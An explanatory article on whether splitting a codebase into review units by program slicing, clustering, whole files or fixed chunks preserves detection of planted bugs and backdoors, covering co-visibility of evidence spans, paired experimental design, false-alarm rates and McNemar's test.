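# Measuring whether splitting code for review preserves detection of inserted bugs and backdoors

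## Splitting a codebase for review, and testing with planted faults

Code review is the examination of source code by someone other than its author, usually before the code goes into use. Most teams review pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer reads, comments on, and then accepts or sends back. A security audit is a similar examination of code already in use. Both often involve more code than anyone can read in one sitting, so teams usually split it into parts and review each part separately. But some faults arise from how two or three distant pieces of code fit together, and a reviewer who sees only one of those pieces may have no way to notice the fault. One way to measure how often this happens is to insert faults deliberately, give the code to people or language models in different arrangements, and count the faults they find.

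### Why reviewers work in parts

The obvious reason to split a codebase for review is its size. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee worked in repositories of 22,000 to 25,000 projects. In the survey, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools began writing it, 60% said this happened more often now, and 13% said less often.

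Those are impressions from a single company. Studies of public repositories conflict on whether pull requests written by AI agents are larger or smaller than those written by people, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). There is less dispute about the total amount of code. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure. By late October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put Claude's share at 90%.

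Using models to read the code does not remove the problem, because a model can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of the developers they surveyed had used AI for review, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. In the same survey, 28% said that at least half the time they encountered AI review comments that were wrong because the reviewer lacked code or documentation from outside the pull request.

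Splitting code into small parts may help reviewers even when it isn't necessary. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment with 50 participants. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites it for the finding that reviewers perform significantly better when changes are small. The same experiment linked working memory to success with delocalized defects, which a reviewer can identify only by reading separate stretches of code together. Splitting the code may therefore make these defects harder to find, even if it helps with other faults.

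Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that reviewers can spot an obvious error within the changed lines far more easily than they can predict a side effect on a distant module. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would also have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

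### Four ways to cut

A decomposition scheme is a rule for dividing code, and a review unit is a part that a reviewer receives. Four schemes recur in the literature.

Program slicing starts from one value at one point in the program, called the slicing criterion, and keeps only the statements connected with it. *LLMxCPG* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities with language models, describes a backward slice as the code that may influence the chosen point and a forward slice as the code that the point may affect. A slice can include lines from several files or stay inside one, as in *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection*, an experiment in which inspectors looked for vulnerable lines in either original or sliced Java files from the web server Apache Tomcat. Choosing the criterion is fairly simple in debugging. In *The Relationship of Slicing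 and Debugging to Program Understanding*, Francel and Rugaber describe a programmer who knows that exactly one output value is wrong and which statement prints it, and so can search only the slice from that statement. A reviewer has no wrong output to start from, so somebody has to guess which points matter. One option is to use a list of dangerous function calls, but developers often write their own wrappers around such calls, which *LLMxCPG* notes makes them harder to detect.

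Clustering groups files, functions or changes by how strongly they depend on or resemble one another. A tool might count the calls and imports between each pair of files, the words they share, or the past changes that touched both, and then group the closely tied files. The reviewer sees a handful of related, usually complete files and nothing from the other groups. Any clustering of a connected program cuts some ties, and it tends to cut weak ones first, such as a single imported constant.

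In whole-file review, the reviewer sees one or more complete files at a time, including comments, but learns how other files use the code only if those files are in the same unit. Everyday review tools come close to this. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that the tools list the changed parts alphabetically by file path and leave the reviewer to work out how they connect. A file's position in that list may also matter. *First Come First Served* (2022) suggests that reviewers start with the first file and may have used up much of their working memory by the last.

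Chunking cuts a file into blocks of fixed size, say 200 lines, without regard to meaning. It needs no program analysis and works on any language, so it is a convenient way to feed code to a language model. However, the block a reviewer sees may begin halfway through a function and lack the imports at the top of the file. Developers also use "chunking" to mean splitting a large pull request into several smaller ones, which is what the interviewees in Newman's study mean when they talk about making authors chunk one.

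### A one-hour limit that lasts 42 days

Suppose a web service should end each login session after an hour, and three short files do the work.

```python
# session.py
import time

def open_session(session):
    session.started_at = time.time()

def session_age(session):
    return time.time() - session.started_at    # seconds

# policy.py
MAX_SESSION_AGE = 3_600_000    # one hour

# gate.py
from session import session_age
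from policy import MAX_SESSION_AGE

def may_enter(session):
    return session_age(session) <= MAX_SESSION_AGE
```

The function in `session.py` returns a session's age in seconds, but `policy.py` sets the one-hour limit in milliseconds, as 3,600,000. `gate.py` then compares the two. Both are plain numbers, so the program runs without an error, but a session that should last an hour stays open for 3,600,000 seconds, or about six weeks. Each file looks correct by itself, because programs commonly store durations in either unit and `gate.py` is right to compare the age with the limit.

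A backward slice from that comparison works well here. It traces the left side into `session.py`, to the subtraction and the line that recorded the starting time, and the right side into `policy.py`, to the constant. The reviewer sees the whole calculation on one screen, without the rest of the service. But someone must first choose this comparison as the slicing criterion, and a list of dangerous function calls would not lead them to a `<=` sign. The slice can also lose the comment that says "one hour", because comments are not statements and a tool may print only the statements in the slice. The reviewer would then see a limit of 42 days and could only suspect that it was unintended.

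Now suppose a clustering tool puts `session.py` and `gate.py` together, because one calls the other, and puts `policy.py` with configuration files that half the service imports. The first reviewer sees a sensible test comparing an age in seconds with a sensibly named constant, `MAX_SESSION_AGE`, but doesn't see the constant's value. The second reviewer sees a number that correctly expresses an hour in milliseconds, perhaps beside other timeouts that really are in milliseconds. A wary first reviewer might still ask for the constant's value, which would expose the fault, but nothing in the grouping gives a reason to ask. If the tool had kept all three files together, one reviewer would have seen all the relevant code, including the comment.

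A file-by-file review fails in much the same way. In alphabetical order, the reviewer reads `gate.py`, then `policy.py`, and reaches the word "seconds" only in the third file. A careful person will remember the constant across three tiny files, but that is much less likely with eighty files in between or a fresh model call for each file. The mismatch is obvious when the three files are open side by side, so the result depends on how many files share a unit and which ones.

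Chunking can't do better than file-by-file review on this fault, because its blocks never combine code from different files, and it can do worse. Suppose `policy.py` is 600 lines long, with a note at the top that all durations are in milliseconds. Splitting the file into 200-line blocks would separate that note from a constant near the end.

Here the reviewer needs to see the unit in `session.py`, the constant with its comment in `policy.py`, and the comparison in `gate.py`. These locations are the fault's evidence span, the smallest set of code locations that a reviewer must see together to establish that the fault exists. A spanning fault is one whose evidence span covers more than one module or file.

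The evidence span can differ from the number of files edited. A developer could have produced the fault by changing one line of `policy.py`, from 3,600 to 3,600,000. Another could have produced exactly the same three files by changing only `session.py`, where a function used to return milliseconds. Each edit touches one file, but the evidence lies in three. The evidence can also span fewer files than the edit. If a developer renames a function across forty files and, in one of them, also writes a loop that stops an item too early, a reviewer can establish the fault from a few adjacent lines. A collection of planted faults that records only the edited files therefore doesn't show how much code a reviewer would have to see.

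### Bugs, vulnerabilities, mutants and backdoors

Fault is the general word, and the studies plant several kinds. A bug is code that does something other than what its author or users intended. The session limit is a bug even if it never harms anyone. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The session limit is also a vulnerability, because a thief who copies a session token now has six weeks to use it. Writers do not always distinguish between the two words. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues say they use them interchangeably in *LAVA*, an influential 2016 paper on inserting vulnerabilities automatically.

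A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made by rule. A mutation tool applies its rules without regard to what the code is for. It might turn the `<=` in `gate.py` into `>=`, which would lock out every new session, and ordinary tests would catch that at once. It might also multiply a constant by a thousand, which would happen to recreate the session fault.

A backdoor is hidden code that gives unauthorised access or privileges to anyone who knows its trigger. The 42-day limit has no trigger and favours nobody in particular, so it would be a vulnerability rather than a backdoor even if a malicious employee had planted it. If `session_age` returned zero whenever the visitor's browser sent a certain string, that would be a backdoor. Unlike the author of a bug, the author of a backdoor wants to keep the reviewer from seeing it, and may scatter its parts over several files to hide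 it.

### Why researchers plant faults

Nobody can count all the real faults that reviewers miss. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, but this count excludes bugs that had not yet caused an incident. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in the commits they approved. That figure also includes only bugs that somebody found later.

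Makers of bug-finding tools have long had this problem. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wrote that people usually judged such a tool by running it to see what it found, and considered the tool that found more to be better. This ranks the tools but doesn't show what fraction of bugs each one misses. Collecting historic bugs is slow. An earlier team took about six months to collect fourteen well-annotated ones, each with an input that triggered it. Published bugs also become less useful as tests over time, because later tools may have learned from them. The same problem now arises when a language model has read both an old bug and its fix.

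A seeded fault, one that somebody puts into code on purpose, avoids this problem because its location is on record. If the experimenter plants fifty faults and a reviewer reports twenty of them, the reviewer missed thirty. False alarms are harder to count, because a reviewer who reports something the experimenter did not plant may be right. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (2020), which injected bugs into programs that run on a blockchain, could count the misses exactly but had to estimate the false alarms, since the original programs might have had bugs of their own. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for testing tools that feed programs large numbers of random inputs, also warns that the original programs may contain bugs nobody planted.

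Planted faults may also be unlike the ones people write. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) calls this the "realism gap" and gives as examples variable names that are obviously machine-generated and steps that do not fit the rest of the program. The gap would bias a test of splitting, because reviewers can spot an odd name within a single file and will find the fault however the code is split. The experiment would then show little loss of detection from splitting, but only because reviewers never needed the other files to find the faults.

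To measure how splitting code affects detection, researchers can plant faults that can't be found without the other files, then give reviewers the same code once in its usual form and once in parts. If the reviewers and their time are comparable, any difference in what they find is due to the split. Splitting could reduce detection, but it could also improve it, because smaller units are easier to read and a slice or a good cluster can bring together lines that are separated in the original files.

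## What each way of splitting can and cannot keep together

Of the four schemes, only program slicing has a mathematical guarantee about what a review unit contains. The guarantee concerns the program's behaviour at one chosen point, so it helps a reviewer only if the fault affects that point. Clusters, whole files and chunks lack this guarantee, but they can be made without guessing where the fault is.

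### Weiser's definition of a slice

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slicing criterion as a pair (i, V), where i is a statement and V is a set of variables. A slice is a program made by deleting statements from the original so that the variables in V still have the same sequence of values when execution reaches i, for every input on which the original halts. Weiser left out inputs that make the original run forever, because no method can ensure that the slice will run forever too.

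Every program is a slice of itself, because deleting nothing satisfies this definition. Reviewers want something shorter, but no algorithm can always find the shortest slice. To prove this, Weiser put arbitrary code just before an assignment to `X` and sliced on the value of `X` at the end. The shortest slice keeps the assignment only if the code before it finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Slicing tools therefore keep any statement that might affect the chosen value. A reviewer may get irrelevant lines, but a sound tool will not leave out a line that affects that value.

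### Slices on a dependence graph

Most tools find slices with a dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and an arrow for each way that one statement can affect another. A data dependence runs from a statement that sets a variable to a statement that may use that value. A control dependence runs from a condition to the statements whose execution it decides. This short program works out the total of an invoice and also logs some loyalty points:

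```text
 1  def scale(x, factor):
 2      return x * factor

 3  def invoice(order):
 4      price = order.price
 5      tax = scale(price, 0.2)
 6      if order.exempt:
 7          tax = 0
 8      points = scale(price, 10)
 9      log(points)
10      total = price + tax
11      return total
```

Line 10 has data dependences on line 4, which sets `price`, and on lines 5 and 7, either of which may have set `tax`. Line 7 has a control dependence on line 6. A tool finds a backward slice by following the arrows backwards from the criterion, and a forward slice by following them forwards.

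| Slice | Lines kept, apart from function headers |
|---|---|
| Backward from `total` at line 10, inside `invoice` only | 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 |
| Backward from `total`, across functions | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 |
| Backward from `total`, across functions, ignoring which call led into `scale` | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 |
| Thin slice from `total`, across functions | 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 |
| Forward from `price` at line 4, across functions | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

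A slice that stays inside `invoice` shows that the tax comes from `scale(price, 0.2)`, but not what `scale` does. If `scale` divided where it should multiply, the reviewer would need the slice across functions to see the bug.

A slice that crosses into other functions can pick up unrelated callers, which Horwitz, Reps and Binkley call the calling-context problem in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*. The slice enters `scale` because of the call on line 5. If the tool then follows the arrows back to every caller of `scale`, it also picks up line 8, which has no effect on the total. Horwitz and colleagues show that Weiser's own method makes this mistake. On a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10, it returns the entire program for a criterion that the running sum cannot affect. They fix this by adding arrows at each call that summarise how the call's inputs affect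 its outputs. The tool can then search the callers without entering the functions they call, and search those functions in a second pass without going back out to unrelated callers.

The direction of a slice also affects which lines stay together. Suppose the company meant to award points on the price after tax. Line 8 is then wrong, and a reviewer needs to compare it with line 10, but neither line affects the other. The backward slice from `total` omits line 8, while the forward slice from `price` happens to contain both lines.

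Thin slicing (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, 2007, *Thin Slicing*) shortens backward slices by keeping only the statements that compute the chosen value or copy it towards the criterion. It drops the conditions that decide whether those statements run, and the statements that only determine which object a pointer leads to. In the invoice program, line 6 disappears and `tax = 0` seems to apply to everyone. Sridharan and colleagues found this acceptable for debugging, because the conditions that mattered were always close to lines in the thin slice and a programmer with the file open would see them. A reviewer who receives only the slice would miss them. Permission checks are usually conditions, so thin slicing can remove the lines that a security reviewer most needs. The tool can add the dropped lines back step by step, but adding all of them restores the ordinary slice.

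### How large slices are

Slices are often too large to serve as review units. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, each with 500 to 900 executable statements, starting from every statement that wrote output. After merging slices that differed by fewer than 30 statements, Weiser had 185, with a median size of 40% of the program and a mean of 44%. The merged slices overlapped so much that reading all of them for one compiler would, on average, mean reading the equivalent of the whole program more than four times.

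With later tools and larger programs, slices were a somewhat smaller share of the program. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covered every slice of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines. With the most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Ignoring calling context made slices 50% larger. A third of the largest program would be about 45,000 lines, which a reviewer would have to split again.

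*LLMxCPG* made much smaller slices, for a language model. It reports removing 68% of the code in single-function datasets and 91% in code spanning several functions. Its slices start from paths that a query has already marked as potentially vulnerable, so the reduction depends on the query finding the right path.

The full size of a slice matters less to someone who knows where the program failed. Sridharan and colleagues simulated a programmer who reads outwards from the failure through the dependence graph until reaching the bug. Over 13 injected bugs, this programmer read 173 statements in thin slices and 579 in ordinary ones. For one bug, accounting for calling context cut the ordinary slice from 8,067 statements to 381, but the number read before reaching the bug fell only from 32 to 26. A reviewer looking for an unknown fault has to read the whole slice to rule one out.

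In six other cases, slicing did not help. Five of those bugs were inside a hash computation spread over several files, and a slice from the failed check included most or all of that computation. The slices contained the faulty lines but left nearly as much to read as before.

### Where the guarantee stops

The most basic limit of slicing is that someone must guess the criterion in advance. Some vulnerability detectors avoid guessing by comparing a vulnerable program with its repaired version. This works in research on old bugs, but a team reviewing new code has no repaired version. Even in research, *LLMxCPG* notes, the comparison can mislead because repairs often include unrelated tidying. Slicing from every output also avoids the guess, but reviewers then read the same code repeatedly, as with Weiser's compilers.

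The guarantee also depends on the graph containing every dependence, and pointers make that hard. If one line sets `a.limit` and another reads `b.limit`, the second depends on the first only if `a` and `b` refer to the same object. A cautious tool includes the dependence whenever they might, which makes slices larger. With a less precise pointer analysis, the simulated programmer in *Thin Slicing* had to read up to 17 times as many statements. *Program slicing with dynamic points-to sets* (Mock, Atkinson and colleagues, 2005) instead used only the pointer targets that appeared when the programs ran, which made slices considerably smaller in programs that often call functions through pointers. But a backdoor that runs only on a secret input would probably not run during those runs, so its pointer targets would be missing from the data.

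Reflection lets a program choose a class or function by name while it runs, sometimes using a name from a text file. Sridharan and colleagues used a slicer that recognises the most common uses of reflection in Java, but they warn that it may miss others, as well as effects that pass through code written in other languages. A graph built by following each thread separately also misses dependencies between concurrent threads, because it has no arrow from one thread's write to another thread's read of the same value.

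Configuration files and build scripts often lie outside the graph. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SLICEMATE* that traditional slicers are tied to particular languages and struggle with incomplete code. A Java slicer can trace a time limit back to the line that loads it from a settings file, but it normally stops there and leaves out the number in the file. It also wouldn't show that a build script replaces a security library with an older version. Weiser handled unseen code by assuming that an external routine reads and changes every variable it can reach. This preserves the guarantee but makes slices much larger, and the reviewer still can't see the missing code.

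A missing check is harder still, because the fault is the absence of a line. Suppose a function deletes an account without first checking that the user is an administrator. A backward slice from the deletion shows everything that leads to it, and an experienced reviewer may notice that the check is missing. But the best evidence may be a neighbouring function that suspends accounts and does make the check. Neither function affects the other, so the slice leaves the neighbour out. Clustering by resemblance might put them together. Sridharan and colleagues faced a similar problem with injected bugs that deleted code. Where the bug had removed a condition or an assignment to a local variable, they used a statement that depended on the deleted one as the target. They excluded bugs that deleted a write to an object's field, because they saw no obvious link between the missing line and the code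 around it.

Language models can produce slices without a dependence graph, but those slices aren't guaranteed to be complete. *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows models omitting relevant statements, adding irrelevant ones and inventing code. In one example, a model replaced the variable name `codepoint` with `keta`. The paper's system prevents such inventions by allowing only words and symbols from the original code, but it can still omit a statement. Chang and colleagues use one model agent to collect code across functions and files, another to look for omissions and irrelevant lines, and a third to make repairs. This was more accurate than earlier slicers on 2,200 programs with slices marked by hand, but accuracy on a test set doesn't ensure that the next slice is complete. An experiment with planted faults therefore needs to check each slice against the fault's evidence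 span. Otherwise, a fault missed because the slicer omitted the relevant lines may be counted as the reviewer's error.

### Clustering and the links it cuts

Clustering usually starts with a coarser graph. *A survey on Code Analysis and Slicing* (2008) defines a module dependence graph as a set of modules with a link wherever one depends on another, for instance by calling its functions or using its variables. A clustering algorithm then divides this graph into groups of modules.

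If the only aim were to avoid cutting links, the best answer would be a single group containing everything, which would leave the codebase unsplit. Many algorithms therefore use a modularity score, which compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would put there. Hansen and Manikas (2015), in *(Automated) Software Modularization Using Community Detection*, give it as

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

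Here m is the number of links in the graph. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if modules i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢⱼ is the number of links expected between them by chance. δ(gᵢ, gⱼ) is 1 if both modules are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count. Q is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected there by chance.

Finding the best division of a large graph takes too long, so algorithms look for a good one. The Louvain method, which Hansen and Manikas used, starts with each module in its own group and moves modules into neighbouring groups as long as this raises the score. It then treats each group as a single module and repeats. Hierarchical clustering keeps joining the two most similar groups until a chosen number remains. Bunch, a widely used research tool, starts from a random division and improves it by moving one module at a time. These methods can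 group the same program differently, so testing one doesn't show how well clustering works in general.

Hansen and Manikas applied the Louvain method to 111 Java systems, treating each class as a module. The developers' own packages scored 0.43 on average, and Louvain's groups scored 0.76. The score is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected there by chance, which can't be negative, so on average at most 24% of links were cut. The true share was probably lower. With ten equal groups, for example, chance would put about a tenth of the links inside them, so a score of 0.76 would mean that 86% were inside and 14% were cut.

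Even a small share can include the link that matters, such as the imported constant in the session-age example, because the score counts links regardless of what passes along them.

### Co-visibility

Co-visibility makes it possible to compare all these schemes in the same terms. Let F be a fault's evidence span, and let U₁, U₂, …, Uₘ be the review units. The fault is co-visible if at least one unit contains the whole span:

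F ⊆ Uᵢ for some i

The units may overlap, as slices usually do. If any one of several evidence spans is enough to establish the fault, a unit needs to contain only one of them. When each unit is a single file, a fault whose evidence lies in several files cannot be co-visible. Fixed-size chunks can avoid some losses within a file by overlapping. For example, 200-line blocks that overlap by 50 lines keep together any evidence that fits within 50 consecutive lines.

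Co-visibility doesn't mean that anyone will notice the fault. For a collection of faults, let c be the share that are co-visible and n the chance that a reviewer notices a fault that is. Let r be the chance that reviewers work out a fault that is not co-visible, by putting together what they reported from separate units. The overall chance of detection is then

D = c × n + (1 − c) × r

A tool can calculate c from the units and the recorded evidence spans, without any reviewers. The other two require experiments with people or models. If 60% of the faults are co-visible and reviewers notice half of those, they find 30% of all the faults when they can't combine reports. If combining reports exposes a fifth of the faults that aren't co-visible, the total rises to 38%.

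When r is zero, detection (D) cannot exceed co-visibility (c). This applies when each reviewer works alone, nobody compares their reports, and a suspicion without evidence doesn't count. When reviewers can combine findings, detection can exceed co-visibility. For example, if only 10% of faults are co-visible, n is 50%, and r is 30%, the reviewers find 32% of the faults.

Combining findings is hard because each fragment can look harmless. For example, a reviewer has to report that a function returns seconds, even though that isn't a bug by itself. If three reviewers each hold one fragment and each has an independent 50% chance of writing down the relevant fact, all three will do so only one time in eight. Someone must then notice that the facts conflict. Requiring reviewers to list the units, permissions and other assumptions in their part could make them more likely to report the relevant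 facts, but would also give the person comparing the reports more to read.

Random placement gives a sense of how badly splitting could go. If a fault has three fragments, each placed independently in one of 20 equal clusters, the second and third each have a 1 in 20 chance of landing in the same cluster as the first. The chance that all three land together is therefore 1 in 400.

Real fragments are usually much more likely to stay together than randomly placed ones, because dependences link them and clustering algorithms are designed to keep linked code together. Suppose two links connect the three fragments in a chain, and each link has an independent 76% chance of staying inside a group, the lower bound from the Java systems. Both links then stay inside a group about 58% of the time, which makes the fault more than 200 times as likely to be co-visible as under random placement. But the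 links behind a particular fault may be weaker than average and so more likely to be cut. In the missing permission check, the two account functions may have no link at all, so clustering based only on dependences would not directly favor keeping them together.

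## Measuring the change in detection

Retention measures the effect of splitting on detection as the detection rate under a decomposition scheme divided by the rate under a reference condition, on the same faults. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 faults in whole files and 40 of the same 100 in slices, the slices have a retention of 80%. Retention is above 100% when a scheme improves detection. It should appear with both rates, because a drop from 5 to 4 of the 100 faults also gives 80%.

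### The same faults under every scheme

In a paired design, every fault is reviewed under each scheme, with equally able reviewers and the same total effort, because otherwise one scheme could get easier faults. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave language models vulnerable functions alone, with the functions they call, or with the functions that call them. Not every function had callers, so the groups differed. GPT-5 Mini caught 90.7% of 442 functions shown alone and 77.4% of 217 shown with their callers, a gap of 13.3 points. On the 213 functions it assessed both ways, the gap was 10.8 points.

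A reviewer who finds a fault in a slice will remember it when reviewing the whole file, so the same person can't review a fault under both schemes. The usual solution is to have one reviewer see the first half of the faults in slices and the second half in whole files, while another reviewer sees the reverse. Each fault then gets a result under both schemes, and each reviewer works under both. Random assignment keeps the stronger reviewers from ending up with the harder halves.

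A model can start fresh every time, but its answers vary between runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, which each produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together the scans flagged 243 places in the code, and only 56 of those were flagged in all ten.

With so much variation, one run per scheme can easily miss a real difference. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code containing a known Linux kernel vulnerability. The model found it in 8 runs, but in 1 of 100 when Heelan supplied more code. With one run of each version, there would have been about a 91% chance that both missed the vulnerability and the two versions looked the same.

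Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise, but not the noise from the choice of which faults to plant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the score differences needed for statistical significance on a test of 164 programming problems. Two models given different sets of problems would need scores about 11 points apart. Giving both models the same problems reduces that to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

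Five runs on the same 200 faults count as a sample of 200 faults, not 1,000. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as those typically reported. Planting several faults in one program causes a similar problem, because a reviewer who understands the program may find them all.

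Equal effort must be measured over the whole codebase. If each unit gets 15 minutes, a scheme that splits the code into 40 units gets ten hours of review, while one that makes 16 gets four. For models, effort can be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that they process. In Lira's experiment, adding the called functions roughly doubled the length of the prompts for C code, so the same number of tokens would have covered about two runs on the function alone. In the Pillow scans, a second run added 32 new findings on average.

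Comparing the reference condition with itself shows how noisy the measurement is. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether further training has changed a model's behavior. Two samples from the same unchanged model should show no difference, so any gap between them is noise. Kaplan also makes changes of known strength to see whether the method detects them. The equivalent in a review experiment would be to delete one essential line from some units and confirm that detection falls.

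### Clean copies and the oracle view

Some of the units should contain no planted fault. The best control is the same code without the fault, divided in the same way. Each reviewer should see only one of the two versions, because comparing them would reveal the fault. Lira and colleagues had no fault-free code, so they could not measure false alarms, and a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

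Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* shows how much testing on a clean copy can change an assessment of models' ability to detect bugs. Fort gave six models one vulnerable function from the FreeBSD operating system, three times each, and they reported the vulnerability in all 18 runs. When given the repaired function, they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

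Fort's test comes close to an oracle view, which shows the reviewer only the evidence span of a fault. Nobody could produce one in real work, because that requires knowing where the fault is, but in an experiment it separates two reasons for missing a fault. If a reviewer finds the fault in the oracle view but misses it in a slice that lacks part of the evidence, the missing evidence is the likely cause. If the slice contains all the evidence and the reviewer still misses the fault, the surrounding code may have distracted them. If reviewers miss the fault even in the oracle view, either it is hard to recognize or the experimenter recorded its evidence span wrongly.

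For the 42-day session limit, the oracle view would contain only a few lines from the three files. Reviewers could infer from that selection alone that these lines deserve attention. The experimenter therefore also needs oracle views of the clean copy, where the limit is 3,600, to find out whether reviewers recognize the fault or just object to whatever they see.

### What counts as finding a fault

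Experimenters commonly use one of three rules to decide whether a reviewer's report is correct. The first requires the exact faulty line. The second accepts any line within δ lines of it, where δ is a small number such as 3. The third ignores the line number and requires the right causal explanation.

The same report can pass one rule and fail another. Suppose the experimenter created the session fault by editing the constant in `policy.py`. A reviewer who points to the comparison in `gate.py` and explains that it compares seconds with milliseconds has understood the fault, but fails both location rules. A second reviewer passes both by pointing to the constant, even if the only complaint is that such a long number is hard to read. For spanning faults, a fairer location rule would accept any line in the evidence span.

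Location rules also favor small units, because someone who picks a line at random has a 5% chance of hitting the faulty one in a 20-line slice but about a 0.1% chance in a 700-line file. The choice of δ can also affect the result. In *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection*, slices and original files were equivalent on one measure when δ was 0, but slices were better when δ was 3.

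An explanation of a bug can be partly correct. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each searched a file from the operating system OpenBSD eight times for a known vulnerability. One of them, Qwen 3.6-plus, named the right function in all eight runs. It presented that function as the main problem in only one run, and it never identified all three conditions behind the vulnerability. Its score could be eight, one or zero out of eight, depending on which of these results the scoring rule requires.

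Someone has to judge the explanations, because a keyword search can reward a wrong answer. In Semgrep's test on the isolated function, one answer from DeepSeek R1 contained all the right keywords and received the top score, although it concluded that the code was safe. Lira and colleagues had one person score all 986 explanations from 0 to 2, with full marks for the correct vulnerability type, location and root cause. Ideally, two judges would score each report without knowing which scheme produced it, using a rule that the experimenter fixed in advance.

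### False alarms add up

Splitting a codebase gives reviewers more occasions to raise a false alarm. If each clean unit has a chance p of producing at least one, and the units are independent, the chance of at least one across k units is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 40 units and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. If the same codebase were split into eight larger units and the rate per unit stayed at 5%, the chance would be 34%, though a larger unit may well produce more false alarms. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 40 units, reviewers would have to raise a false alarm in only about one clean unit in 800. A rate per unit is therefore hard to interpret without the number of units, and the rate for the whole codebase is easier to compare.

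A scheme can also appear to detect more only because its reviewers report more problems. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested automated reviewers on pull requests with known bugs. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 caught 27% of the bugs and made about five useful comments for every wrong or irrelevant one. When prompted to look again for bugs it had missed, it caught 33%, but the ratio fell to about two to one.

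In the same experiment, fewer than 4% of the single-pass comments identified the known bug, but a model acting as judge rated 84% of the comments useful, since many made some other valid suggestion. Counting every comment that missed the known bug as a false alarm would therefore make the reviewer look much worse than it was judged to be. In a planted-fault experiment, people need to check at least a sample of the reports that match no planted fault. Those that turn out to be real bugs should count neither as false alarms nor towards the detection rate.

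One fair way to compare schemes is at the same number of false alarms. Reviewers attach a confidence to each report, and the experimenter goes through each scheme's reports from most to least confident until reaching, say, ten false alarms across the codebase. The scheme that has caught more planted faults by then is better at that number of false alarms. Another fair comparison is to give each scheme the same total resources, including the time people spend investigating false alarms.

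Repeating a review and keeping only the reports that recur may remove many false alarms. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model five times on the same code, and about half of the reports that matched no reference finding appeared only once. The models usually found the same reference vulnerabilities each time. But every extra run uses part of the budget, and the filter would also discard a real fault that a model finds once in ten attempts.

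### An example with 200 invented faults

In an invented example, an experimenter plants 200 faults and compares reviewing slices with reviewing whole files, at equal effort and with equally many false alarms. Reviewers catch 120 faults in whole files and 118 in slices, so retention is 98%. They catch 90 faults under both schemes, 30 only in whole files, and 28 only in slices, and they miss the other 52 under both.

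McNemar's test is the standard way to compare paired yes-or-no results like these. It uses only the faults on which the schemes disagree, because a fault that both catch or both miss doesn't favor either. If b is the number caught only in whole files and c the number caught only in slices, the test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the schemes were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and z would fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of experiments. Here z is 2/√58, or 0.26. The p-value is 0.79, so equally good schemes would produce a gap at least this large 79% of the time. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends this version of the test or a slightly adjusted one called mid-p. It advises against the "exact" version, which needs noticeably more pairs to detect the same difference.

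A high p-value like this one means only that the experiment failed to show a difference, as Av‐Gay, Parajulee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*. It doesn't show that slicing is harmless, because a small experiment will usually fail to show a difference even when there is a large one.

The range of differences that fit the data is more informative. The detection rate in slices is one percentage point lower, so the difference d is −0.01. With n faults, its standard error is

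√( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

This gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −8.5 to +6.5 points. Reviewers might catch anywhere from 8.5 points fewer of such faults with slices than with whole files to 6.5 points more, so the experiment hasn't shown that the schemes are equal.

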